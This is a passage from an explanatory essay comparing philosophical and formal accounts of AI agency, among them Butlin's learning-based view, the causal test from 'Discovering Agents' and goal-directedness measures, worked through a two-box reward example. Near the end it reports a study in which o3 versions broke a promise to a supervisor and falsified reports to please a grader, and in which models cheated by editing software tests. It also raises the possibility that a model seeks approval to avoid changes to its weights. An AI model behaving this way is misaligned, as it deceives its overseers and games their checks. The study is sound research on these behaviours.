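2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about "input-output-input contingencies" influences the process, and its function is to promote a specific kind of feedback over episodes of interaction.

An input-output-input contingency is a fact about what a system will probably face next if it produces a given output in a given situation. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is reward, and the process promotes a high return.

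To be an agent, a system must have learned its outputs because of what they lead to. It isn't enough that it learned them and that they are useful later. A robot that an engineer programmed to cross a maze efficiently fails this test because it has learned nothing, even though its moves have instrumental value. AlexNet has learned, but its labels lead to nothing it could exploit.

Butlin explains why a system's past should matter by comparing goals with biological functions. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that stops pumping has failed to perform its function. Learning from feedback also preserves features of a system because of their effects, which gives those features functions. But not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. A gas leak can last because the fumes overcome everyone who comes to fix it, yet poisoning people is not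 the leak's function. Butlin therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who ties functions to particular processes such as natural selection and learning from feedback. To have a goal, a system must also produce some outputs that we can explain by how they contribute to reward over an episode.

Butlin reaches these verdicts:

| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | Credit for a reward passes back to the choices that led to it |
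| R-Max, which learns a table of what each action leads to and calculates several steps ahead | Yes | It picks actions for their later rewards, using a model it has learned |
| Monte Carlo control, which averages the total reward that followed each choice | Yes | Where a choice leads affects the total |
| A planner with a model supplied by a programmer | No | It doesn't learn |
| Bandit learner | Generally no | Its choices don't change what it faces next |
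| Policy trained by reward, then frozen | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| Copy of a trained agent, made by supervised learning | No | The copy's own training was not sensitive to instrumental value |
| Language model trained only to predict | No | In training, its outputs never affected its inputs |

Most of the selectors described so far learn by policy gradients. Like Monte Carlo control, these methods credit a choice with the reward that followed it, without recording which state it led to. The reasoning behind the verdict on Monte Carlo control should therefore apply to them too.

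On Butlin's view, a selector gradually becomes an agent as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after its developers stop training it. This avoids the odd result that a selector loses its agency as soon as training ends. However, the causal definition in *Discovering Agents* can imply that a frozen policy is not an agent.

### One choice per task

Suppose a selector picks one of ten prompts, and the generator then labels a sentence "subjective" or "objective". The reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one, and each sentence is unrelated to the last. The selector learns from reward which prompt suits which kind of sentence, but its choices don't affect which sentence comes next, so its learning can't be sensitive to such effects. It therefore fails Butlin's second condition, as does the combined system, which is a classifier much like AlexNet except that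 part of its training used reward instead of correct labels. On the instrumental view, then, adding a selector that chooses goals by reinforcement learning isn't enough for agency.

A person playing a slot machine also faces a bandit problem and is still an agent. But that person has learned many other behaviors from their consequences, while the selector has learned only from its bandit problem.

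A looser definition of agency would include the prompt-picker. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) quotes an indicator of agency from a 2023 report by Butlin and others: learning from feedback and "selecting outputs so as to pursue goals". The prompt-picker learns from feedback and selects outputs. Whether it satisfies the indicator depends on what counts as pursuing a goal, and it has no goals in the sense used in Butlin's 2022 paper.

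Selectors that write their prompts word by word are harder to classify. Each word becomes part of the selector's input for the next, and reward for the finished prompt makes all its words more likely. Training can therefore reinforce the first half of a prompt for what it allows the second half to do. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of slides from a Sorbonne course, Butlin later accepted this as sensitivity to instrumental value in chatbots trained by reward. In 2022, however, Butlin denied that translation programs that compare several possible sentences before choosing one are agents, because the whole sentence is the output and the program doesn't choose it for its effect on later inputs.

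Most selectors that write prompts pass if each word counts as an output, but most fail if only the whole prompt does. If words count, a language model that had learned from reward to write limericks would pass too, so the selector's agency would not come from choosing goals for a generator.

A single choice can also set off several steps in the world. In the earlier example, the selector learned to set the generator's target return to 0.9 instead of 1, and the generator then looked for the prize before opening a box. The selector alone fails the test for agency because it faced a bandit problem. The combined system has a better case because looking led to the prize, which raised the total reward that trained the selector, much as in Monte Carlo control. But the system could only learn which of two ready-made routines to use, so it could not have discovered that looking should come first.

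### How credit reaches a look

That discovery becomes possible if the selector chooses twice. Suppose a robot plays the prize-or-frog game, and its selector chooses among three goal inputs: "look", "open box 1" and "open box 2". The generator, trained on recordings of people, turns each input into movements. Looking gives a reward of −0.1 and reveals where the prize is, and the selector must then choose a box. Opening a box ends the episode, with a reward of +1 for the prize or −1 for the frog.

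The selector learns by Q-learning, with all estimates starting at 0 and γ equal to 1. After each step, the training program adds half of the error to the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ½ [R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the prize is in box 1 in the first round and alternates after that, and the selector happens to look and then open the right box every time. In the first round, looking leads to the state "prize seen in box 1", where no choice has any value yet. The error is −0.1 + 0 − 0 = −0.1, so the value of looking falls to −0.05. The selector then opens box 1 and gets the prize. The error for this choice is 1, so the value of opening box 1 in that state rises to 0.5. The second round is similar, except that the prize is in box 2.

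In the third round, looking leads back to "prize seen in box 1", where opening box 1 now has a value of 0.5. The error for looking is

−0.1 + 0.5 − (−0.075) = 0.475

and half of this raises the value of looking from −0.075 to about 0.16.

| Round | Where the prize is | Error for looking | New value of looking | New value of opening that box after seeing the prize in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box 1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.5 |
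| 2 | Box 2 | −0.05 | −0.075 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Box 1 | 0.475 | 0.163 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Box 2 | 0.238 | 0.281 | 0.75 |

With more rounds, the value of looking approaches −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. Opening a box without looking is worth 0 on average, so the selector learns to look first. It needs some random exploration to learn this, because the estimated value of looking is −0.075 after two rounds, and a selector that always picked the highest estimate would then stop looking.

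If the training program credited each choice only with its immediate reward (γ = 0), the value of looking would settle at −0.1. The selector would then open boxes without looking and average a reward of 0.

Monte Carlo control also learns to look. At first, the selector picks a box at random even after looking, so looking earns a total of 0.9 half the time and −1.1 the other half, averaging −0.1. In the same records, opening the box with the prize earns 1 and opening the other earns −1. Once the selector has changed its second choice to opening the box with the prize, looking always earns a total of 0.9.

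This selector passes Butlin's test because the term Q(s′, a′) makes its learning depend on what looking leads to, and the learning raises the return over the episode. The selector in internal RL and the advisor that gives new advice every five steps of a software repair pass for the same reason. The online essay *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* also associates agency with intermediate steps that a system takes without valuing them in themselves, but it discusses how a system acts, not how it learned to act.

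### Movements learned by imitation

When the robot looks, the generator produces the movement. The generator learned by prediction, and prediction alone doesn't satisfy Butlin's second condition. The PhilPeople abstract of Butlin's *The agency in language agents* raises a similar doubt about systems built around language models, because they select outputs by querying the model.

Suppose the people in the recordings habitually tapped the lid twice before lifting it to look, and the generator copies this. The robot lifts the lid instead of opening a box immediately because looking led to prizes in the past, but it taps the lid because people in the recordings did. If each tap reduced the reward by 0.01, the value of looking would fall to 0.88. The selector would still choose looking, and the robot would still tap because the selector has no goal input for looking without tapping.

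In the formula for the combined system, Σ π(g | s) p(x | g, s), only the learning behind the first factor was sensitive to instrumental value. Butlin requires this sensitivity for only some of an agent's outputs and accepts that not everything an agent does is an action. The combined system can therefore qualify as an agent through the choices that reward has shaped, even if imitation explains the details of its movements.

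The people in the recordings presumably lifted lids to find things, so lifting a lid had instrumental value for them. That doesn't support calling the generator an agent. Butlin argues that when a system is trained by supervised learning to reproduce a reinforcement learner's choices, instrumental value explains the copy's behaviour only through the origin of its training data.

### Looking ahead

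Q-learning leaves the selector with a table of values that contains 0.9 for looking but no record of what looking leads to. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment for *forward search* can do what might reasonably be called acting for reasons. Forward search means working out where each option would lead before choosing one.

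An R-Max selector could do this in the two-box game. It would learn from its own trials that looking has a reward of −0.1 and reveals the prize, and that opening the box with the prize has a reward of 1. It would then calculate −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 for looking and (½ × 1) + (½ × −1) = 0 for opening a box blindly.

The two selectors behave alike until something changes. Suppose the penalty for looking rises from 0.1 to 1.5. As soon as the R-Max selector has the new figure in its table, it calculates −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 and stops looking. The Q-learner looks twice more before it stops, because its estimate falls first from 0.9 to 0.2 and then to −0.15. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between goal-directed behaviour and habit, and the online essay *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a standard reinforcement learning textbook's version of the comparison.

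Forward search can choose badly if its model makes wrong predictions. Suppose the selector took its predictions from a generator trained on experts who already knew where the prize was. Because of the error that Ortega and colleagues describe, opening a box without looking would seem to be worth 1. Looking first is worth only 0.9, so the selector would never look and would average 0. It would still be acting for a reason, since it would choose the option it mistakenly predicted to be better.

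Searching ahead is not enough to show that a system has the fuller kinds of agency. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report that Butlin co-wrote, cites MuZero, a game-playing system that learns a model of each game and plans with it. The report allows that even a simple learner that plays noughts and crosses is an agent in a broad sense, but reserves *intentional* agency for systems that set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. A model that represents the future outcomes of its options may be able to reason about means and ends, but this is not enough for intentional agency.

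### Designed selectors and lucky ones

Daniel Dennett asked why, on Dretske's account, the links between environment, internal state and behaviour must come from learning rather than evolution or design. Butlin answers that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks low temperatures and turns on the heating. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer, so something in the plant must track the season. Butlin admits that this answer is unsatisfying, and adds that agents may need some independence from what their designers knew. Butlin accepts Dretske's requirement without fully defending it.

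Neither example helps much with planners, which Butlin also excludes. A planner that a programmer has given the rules of the two-box game does the same calculation as the R-Max selector and gets the same result, 0.9. If the programmer changes the penalty for looking to 1.5, the planner stops looking because it compares the consequences of its options, which a thermostat never does. The only difference between the planner and the R-Max selector is that a programmer filled in the planner's tables. The planner's lack of independence from its designers is a better reason to exclude it, but independence comes in degrees. The R-Max selector also got its reward, its goal inputs and its learning rule from a designer.

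Butlin argues more convincingly that agents must be sensitive to instrumental value than that this sensitivity must come from learning. Butlin sometimes refers to a history of "learning or selection", which could allow an animal whose behaviour is entirely inherited to count as an agent. Butlin also acknowledges that the view still needs testing on biological cases.

Another objection comes from a well-known thought experiment in which an exact replica of a living adult human emerges from a swamp by chance. The replica would walk and talk like the original, but it has never learned anything, so Butlin's view implies that it is not an agent at first, which Butlin thinks is correct.

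With small machines, such coincidences are quite likely. If we fill the two-box selector's table with random numbers and it always picks the option with the highest number, it will look with probability 1/3, and it will choose the right box in each of the two states that can follow with probability 1/2. One untrained selector in twelve (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) will therefore play the game perfectly. On the instrumental view, the trained selector is an agent and the lucky one isn't, although nobody could tell them apart by watching them play. Their behaviour has different explanations, since the trained selector looks because looking led to prizes and the lucky one looks because of a random number.

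That difference matters if we use the word "agent" to explain why a system behaves as it does. If we only want to predict what it will do next, the contents of the table are enough. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) takes the second approach, defining an agent as a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways. A planner with a supplied model would seem to meet that definition. Butlin objects that accounts based on a system's present reasoning have difficulty distinguishing AlexNet from a Q-learner. Neither reasons much when choosing, but they produce their outputs for very different reasons.

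Butlin's own account must distinguish sharply between two ways of copying a trained selector. If an engineer copies its weights to another computer, the copy's behaviour presumably still results from the original training. If the engineer instead trains a fresh network to reproduce the selector's choices, the new network is not an agent. Schmidhuber's single network, ONE, is a borderline case because it is retrained on recordings of a copy that learned from reward. ONE counts as an agent if the relevant process includes the copy's learning, but not if that process is only the retraining, although ONE contains the same skill either way.

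### Reward without foresight

In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Alex Turner, whose doctorate was on reinforcement learning theory, warns against inferring from the training method that a system plans or pursues a goal it represents internally. Turner reviews several reasons for expecting reward to produce such thinking and considers none of them strong evidence. Reinforcement learning works well on games and robots, it can strengthen behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, and in many versions the learner's current behaviour determines its later training data. Turner does see some evidence in the brains of humans and other animals, which seem to learn in a related way, since some humans do pursue goals.

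One reader of the essay offered a further reason. Prediction is scored in detail at every token, which leaves little room for anything else to develop. In reinforcement learning, reward is often rare and distant, so a learner can't succeed without taking instrumental steps, and it may develop representations of goals to guide them.

Turner's warning is compatible with Butlin's view because Turner is asking a different question. The Q-learning selector that learned to look consists of seven numbers, three for its first choice and two for each of the states that can follow. It doesn't plan or represent a prize. Butlin would still call it an agent because of how it learned those numbers. Because this definition is so broad, knowing that something is an agent in this sense tells us little about how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

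*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) makes the related point that a system trained with a reward function may not adopt it as its goal. Suppose the prize always glittered during training, and the selector learned to open whichever box glitters. If someone then put glitter on the frog, the selector would open the frog's box. On Butlin's account, this would be a mistake, because the selector's training promoted reward. Someone who looked only at how the selector works might conclude that it wanted glitter and got it.

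### Models trained over long tasks

A generator trained only to predict fails Butlin's test, but many current language models have also learned from reward. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, describes such training as the basis for agency in artificial systems. One of Sripada's slides shows this problem: Julia has two sisters and a brother, Martin. How many sisters does Martin have? The first step of the worked solution is that there are three girls in total. If reward for correct final answers taught a model to write such steps first, it learned to write them because they help it reach the correct answer, since each line becomes part of the input from which it writes the next.

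According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin says in later work that chatbots trained with rewards are agents, with the reservation that developers typically rewarded them for single replies and not for whole conversations. Such training could teach a chatbot to begin a reply in a way that helps the reply end well, but not to ask a question now because the answer will be useful three messages later.

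Training over long tasks removes this limitation. Suppose a model repairs software and receives a reward only if the repaired program works. It searches the code, edits a file and runs a test. Each command affects what the model reads next, and the final reward makes the commands that led to it more likely. Such a model meets both of Butlin's conditions without a selector. If engineers then add a selector that picks one prompt per task, they are adding it to a model that is already an agent.

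The model is still an agent in this sense only as far as its training explains its outputs. Much of what it writes may come from prediction, like the robot's taps on the lid. The length of the training episodes also matters. If every episode ended within an hour, training gave no step credit for a benefit that came the next day. A model that takes steps toward such a benefit may be imitating people who plan that far ahead, or it may have extended what it learned on shorter tasks. On the instrumental view, if the model is only imitating, its steps are not actions, even if a good planner would take exactly the same ones.

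## Whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects

Butlin's test depends on how a system learned. *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, instead defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

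### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

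pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3, so it should go right.

Three variables describe one run: the mouse's choice D, its final position X, and U, which is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. For each of these, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* (D̃, X̃ and Ũ) that specifies the rule that produces it. X̃ is the number p, Ũ is the number q, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. Picking the mouse up and moving it intervenes on X for a single run, while changing the ice intervenes on X̃, a change the mouse can discover over many runs.

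If q falls to 0.1, going right brings the cheese only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this goes left. If p falls to 0.25 instead, the mouse also goes left, because it usually slips and has to aim away from the cheese. If both fall, going right is best again.

The procedure for finding agents has three steps:

1. Hold all variables fixed except two, change one of these, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both p and q. The ice responds to nothing, so no mechanism has an arrow into X̃.
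2. Find out which arrows between mechanisms are *terminal*, meaning that they show what the system values for its own sake. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ is therefore not terminal, and position has only instrumental value. The arrow from Ũ to D̃ is terminal because nothing in the model lies beyond the cheese. It must also disappear if the mouse's choice stops having any effect, which it does.
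3. For each terminal arrow, label the variable it leads to a decision and the variable it comes from a utility. In this case the choice is a decision and the cheese is its utility.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, including that agents choose the best option after every change. Real learners do this only approximately.

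### A higher penalty for looking

We can try the same experiments on the combined system in the two-box game. Its selector has learned to look, at a penalty of 0.1, and then choose the box with the prize. If the penalty rises to 1.5, looking is no longer worthwhile, and a selector still in training soon stops looking. A frozen selector keeps choosing to look and loses half a point per round. The generator doesn't adapt in either case and lifts the lid whenever it receives the input "look".

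The table shows the average reward per round after several possible changes, once a selector in training has had time to learn.

| Change | Selector still in training | Frozen selector |
|---|---|---|
| None | Looks and wins: 0.9 | Looks and wins: 0.9 |
| The penalty for looking rises to 1.5 | Opens a box blindly: 0 | Still looks: −0.5 |
| Looking gives random information | Opens a box blindly: 0 | Still looks: −0.1 |
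| Someone swaps the generator's responses to "open box 1" and "open box 2" | Looks, then asks for the other box: 0.9 | Gets the frog: −1.1 |
| The frog is worth 1 and the prize −1 | Looks, then opens the frog's box: 0.9 | Gets the prize: −1.1 |

In the resulting graph, a chain of arrows leads from the first goal input to the generator's first movement, then to the selector's observation, the second goal input, the second movement and the reward. The first movement also has an arrow directly to the reward because of the penalty. The prize's location has arrows to the selector's observation and the reward.

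The reward rule, the generator and the rule for what looking reveals each have an arrow to the selector's policy. Only the arrow from the reward rule is terminal. If the reward were the same whatever happened, the selector would have no reason to respond to changes in the generator or in what looking reveals. The goal inputs are therefore decisions, and the reward is their utility. No mechanism has an arrow into the generator, so it has the same role as the ice, in that its behaviour affects what the selector should choose but it doesn't adapt to anything itself.

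Freezing the selector removes every arrow into its policy. The graph then has no decisions and no utilities, so it contains no agent.

The mouse makes only one choice per run, so this test doesn't require a task in which one choice sets up another. A selector that picks one prompt per sentence passes during training, because it would switch to another prompt if that prompt began to produce the right labels. A selector trained on a bandit problem can therefore be an agent on the causal definition, but not on Butlin's.

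### The training process and the finished policy

Kenton and colleagues consider what would happen if a heater started to cool the room instead of warming it. An existing thermostat would still turn it on in the cold, but if the thermostat's designers had known about the change, they would have designed it differently. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. For the same reason, they count a reinforcement-learning system as an agent if its training process is included, but they generally don't count the finished policy alone as one. They argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

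If we include the training process, though, the generator may already have been part of an agent before anyone added a selector. If the training texts had continued differently, training would have produced different predictions. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar system, in which one network, the critic, predicts the reward R for each option and another network uses those predictions to choose. They count the critic as an agent whose utility is −(R − Y)², where Y is its prediction for the chosen option. By the same reasoning, a next-token predictor in training is an agent whose utility is its accuracy. Adding a selector would then create a second agent, which adapts to the game's reward.

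Butlin counts a frozen learner as an agent because learning from consequences still explains its behaviour. The two accounts disagree in both directions:

| System | Butlin's view | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|
| Two-box selector in training | Agent | Agent |
| The same selector, frozen | Agent | Not an agent |
| Selector in training that picks one prompt per task | Generally not an agent | Agent |
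| Planner with a model supplied by a programmer | Not an agent | Agent, if someone can inform it of changes |
| Selector whose random table happens to play perfectly | Not an agent | Not an agent |

Butlin's account helps explain why the frozen selector looks, while the causal definition is more useful for predicting what it will do when the penalty rises. Whether we examine the frozen policy or the training process also matters for safety. Suppose a company trains a content recommender to maximise the clicks predicted by a user model, which is based on past users' behaviour. If recommendations changed people's opinions differently, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different recommender. Kenton and colleagues take this dependence, which a test of only the frozen recommender would miss, as a sign that the system influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

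### Adapting with fixed weights

A frozen selector can still adapt if its input includes a record of earlier rounds. Suppose its developers train it on sessions of 20 rounds. In each session the penalty for looking is either 0.1 or 1.5, with equal probability, and the selector can see its past rewards. The best policy is to look in the first round, which leads to an average total of 8.75 per session. If the penalty is 0.1, the selector keeps looking and earns 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the penalty is 1.5, it loses 0.5 in the first round and then opens boxes without looking, for an average total of −0.5. After the developers freeze its weights, the selector can still adjust to the penalty after one round.

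Ortega and colleagues describe a general way for a fixed sequence model to adapt to hidden facts about its task. If the model treats its own past actions as interventions, choosing an action amounts to *Thompson sampling*. The model draws a guess about the hidden facts according to their current probabilities, then acts as an expert would if the guess were right. The guesses improve as evidence grows, and under broad conditions the model's behaviour approaches the expert's.

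The frozen selector's rule for a single round changes, even though its overall policy does not, since the same complete record always leads to the same probabilities for its next choice. The experiment with the mouse also examines the single-round rule, because the mouse learns from earlier runs. Under the causal definition, the selector should therefore count as an agent with respect to changes in the penalty, but it may not with respect to other changes. If someone swapped the generator's responses, which never happened in training, the selector might open the frog's box for the whole session.

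In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent chooses almost optimally under a large enough set of known changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

The two-box game can illustrate the idea. Suppose looking indicates the right box with probability r and the wrong box otherwise, where r is more than 1/2. With a penalty of c, looking first earns an average of

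r − (1 − r) − c = 2r − 1 − c

The best selector therefore stops looking when c rises above 2r − 1. If we tell a selector about increasing penalties and it stops looking once c passes 0.6, we can calculate that r = 0.8. The selector must contain this information in some form, or it could not stop at the right point. With enough experiments of this kind, we could recover the rest of the causal model from the selector's choices. A selector that adapts only through retraining doesn't need such a model, because it can learn new values from the environment after every change.

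### Agent or device

Two other proposals measure agency by degree. Both build on Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* is a system that usually takes the best action for some goal. If the two are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

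P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_d is the probability of the observed outputs if the system is a device, calculated as a weighted average over possible devices. M_g is the corresponding average over agents with different goals.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four balloons. They compared two explanations of its path. Under the device explanation, the triangle chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it. Under the agent explanation, it had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, its path was hundreds of millions of times more probable under the device explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, its path was about 900 times more probable under the agent explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent.

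This method can classify a frozen policy as an agent. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that chose moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network plays well even without searching ahead, and describing it as trying to win is much easier than listing its weights.

To apply the method to the two-box selector, we would need a record of its inputs and choices, a set of possible devices, a set of possible goals and a model of the game that includes the generator. The selector could follow any of 12 fixed rules, only one of which plays perfectly. If all 12 are equally likely devices, perfect play has probability 1/12 on the device explanation. If the only possible goals are getting the prize and getting the frog, and agents make no mistakes, it has probability 1/2 on the agent explanation. The probability that the selector is an agent is then

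(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/12) = 0.86

With ten equally likely goals, only one of which leads to perfect play, the result falls to 0.55. In such a small game, the result depends heavily on which goals the observer considers. Kenton and colleagues similarly argue that when a system has very few possible behaviours, describing it by its goal can't be much shorter than describing what it does. They also object that because this method considers only what a system actually does, it could count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

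### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare predictions based on a goal with random guessing. For a policy π and a utility function U, their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum is over the decisions in an episode, and n is the number of options at each. The policy π_β models someone who pursues U more or less consistently. For a single decision, it gives option d a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d). If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β increases, the policy chooses the best option more reliably. A negative β describes someone who tries to do badly, so a policy that always fails can score as highly as one that always succeeds.

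Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards it 80% of the time, so with natural logarithms the score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

In the two-box game, the selector chooses among three options and then between two. To keep the rounds the same length, suppose that after opening a box blindly it chooses between two buttons that do nothing. With a penalty of 0.1, the trained selector always makes the single best choice and gets the maximum score, log 3 + log 2 = 1.79. When the penalty rises to 1.5, the frozen selector's score for the game's reward falls to 0, because it now earns −0.5 per round, the same as a selector that chose at random and so looked a third of the time. Assuming that the frozen selector wants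 the reward therefore no longer helps to predict its choices.

A selector that adapts to the new penalty scores 0.41, which is lower than 1.79 because opening either box is now equally good, so playing well is weaker evidence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a grid world with a cliff, where enlarging the target from one square to three lowered the best policy's score from 37.8 to 16.8.

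The score also depends on the choice of utility function. If U includes only the prize and the frog, and not the penalty, the frozen selector still scores 1.79 after the change. MacDermott and colleagues also describe how to search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts behaviour. Calculating the score requires the selector's choices, a utility function or a class of them, and the ability to run other policies in the game with the generator attached.

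For a language model, the utility should concern something that the model's text affects, such as the state of the game. Defining it over the text itself would be uninformative, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly what it produces. A predictor in training scores 0 for any goal about the text it receives, because it can't influence that text.

MacDermott and colleagues see their measure as more practical than the test in *Discovering Agents*, whose result depends on how someone draws the graph. In the mouse example, that test finds an agent if p and q are mechanism variables, but not if the same facts are represented as ordinary variables. They acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations observed, and suggest that repeating the measurement after interventions might fix this. The fall from 1.79 to 0 is an example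 of how much such an intervention can reveal.

### Goal-directedness in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure something slightly different: how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. Their formula is

(actual return − return from random choices) / (return with full use of its abilities − return from random choices)

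In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was imprecise. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated which blocks it would pick if it measured just as carefully when building a tower. If towers averaged 14 cm with randomly chosen blocks, 17 cm in the simulation, and 16 cm when the model built them, the model would score 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choice.

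Most of the eight models tested fell short of a full score, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these results describe the technology in early 2025. Measuring a block is useful as a means to an end, like looking for the prize, but the study didn't test whether the models would measure less if measuring took much more effort.

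Other work from 2025 is more theoretical. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases what it calls "functional agency" on the causal definition. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose reading properties such as goal persistence from a model's activations, but report no experiments. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The two-box selector gives this argument some support, since its score after the change is either 0 or 1.79 depending on which goal we test for. But once we fix the goal, calculation alone determines the score.

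### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on language models that comes close to the causal test. They changed what the models believed about the *grader*, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during reinforcement learning, and observed whether the models' behaviour changed.

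They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model to predict these documents, and a second copy to predict documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents described only what each authority wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The second authority was necessary because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too. For a behaviour f, the measure is

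rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't − rate of f when the preferences are reversed

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other to believe that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

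| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test that tempted the model to falsify reports showed a similar pattern. The researchers also instilled beliefs about harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of tasks. Their behavior changed much less when two other authorities conflicted, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, which makes it less likely that they had simply become more responsive to any authority.

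Højmark and colleagues also studied two models that another group had trained with rewards for passing software tests and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one evaluation of programming style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

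The late version of o3 changed its behaviour after learning about a different reward rule, although nobody rewarded the new behaviour. The frozen two-box selector can't do this. The result is good evidence that this version of o3 meets the causal definition, at least for changes in the reward rule. But reinforcement learning had changed the model's own weights, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a selector to a fixed generator would have the same effect.

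The evidence for a growing tendency comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The experiment does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The second step of the procedure in *Discovering Agents* suggests a way to test this. Researchers could convince the model that the grader's approval no longer affects anything else, then check whether the model still does what the grader wants.

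## Whether a generative model can become an agent without a reinforcement learner

Nearly every candidate for agency so far has had either a selector or a generator trained with reward. If a generator can become an agent without that training, a reward-trained selector isn't necessary. The boldest case for this comes from neuroscience, where some researchers think prediction alone can explain action.

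### Making a prediction come true

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed *active inference*, a theory of how brains perceive and act. It builds on the idea that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and learns from the errors. Suppose you predict that you will be holding a cup of tea, but your hand is empty. You can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup. According to active inference, the brain uses the same calculation to revise its predictions and to act.

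In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit explains that the brain turns a prediction into a movement by taking the predicted future state as given and inferring which muscle positions would most probably go with it. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) similarly describes choosing an action as assuming that one's goals were achieved and inferring what one probably did. The Decision Transformer also infers actions from assumed success, and has the risks described earlier. Kulveit thinks the account of perception is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but its extension to action is more disputed.

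A simplified formula shows when an error leads to action. Let m be the body temperature that a brain predicts by default, o the temperature it senses and μ its current estimate. The brain minimises

(o − μ)² + k(μ − m)²

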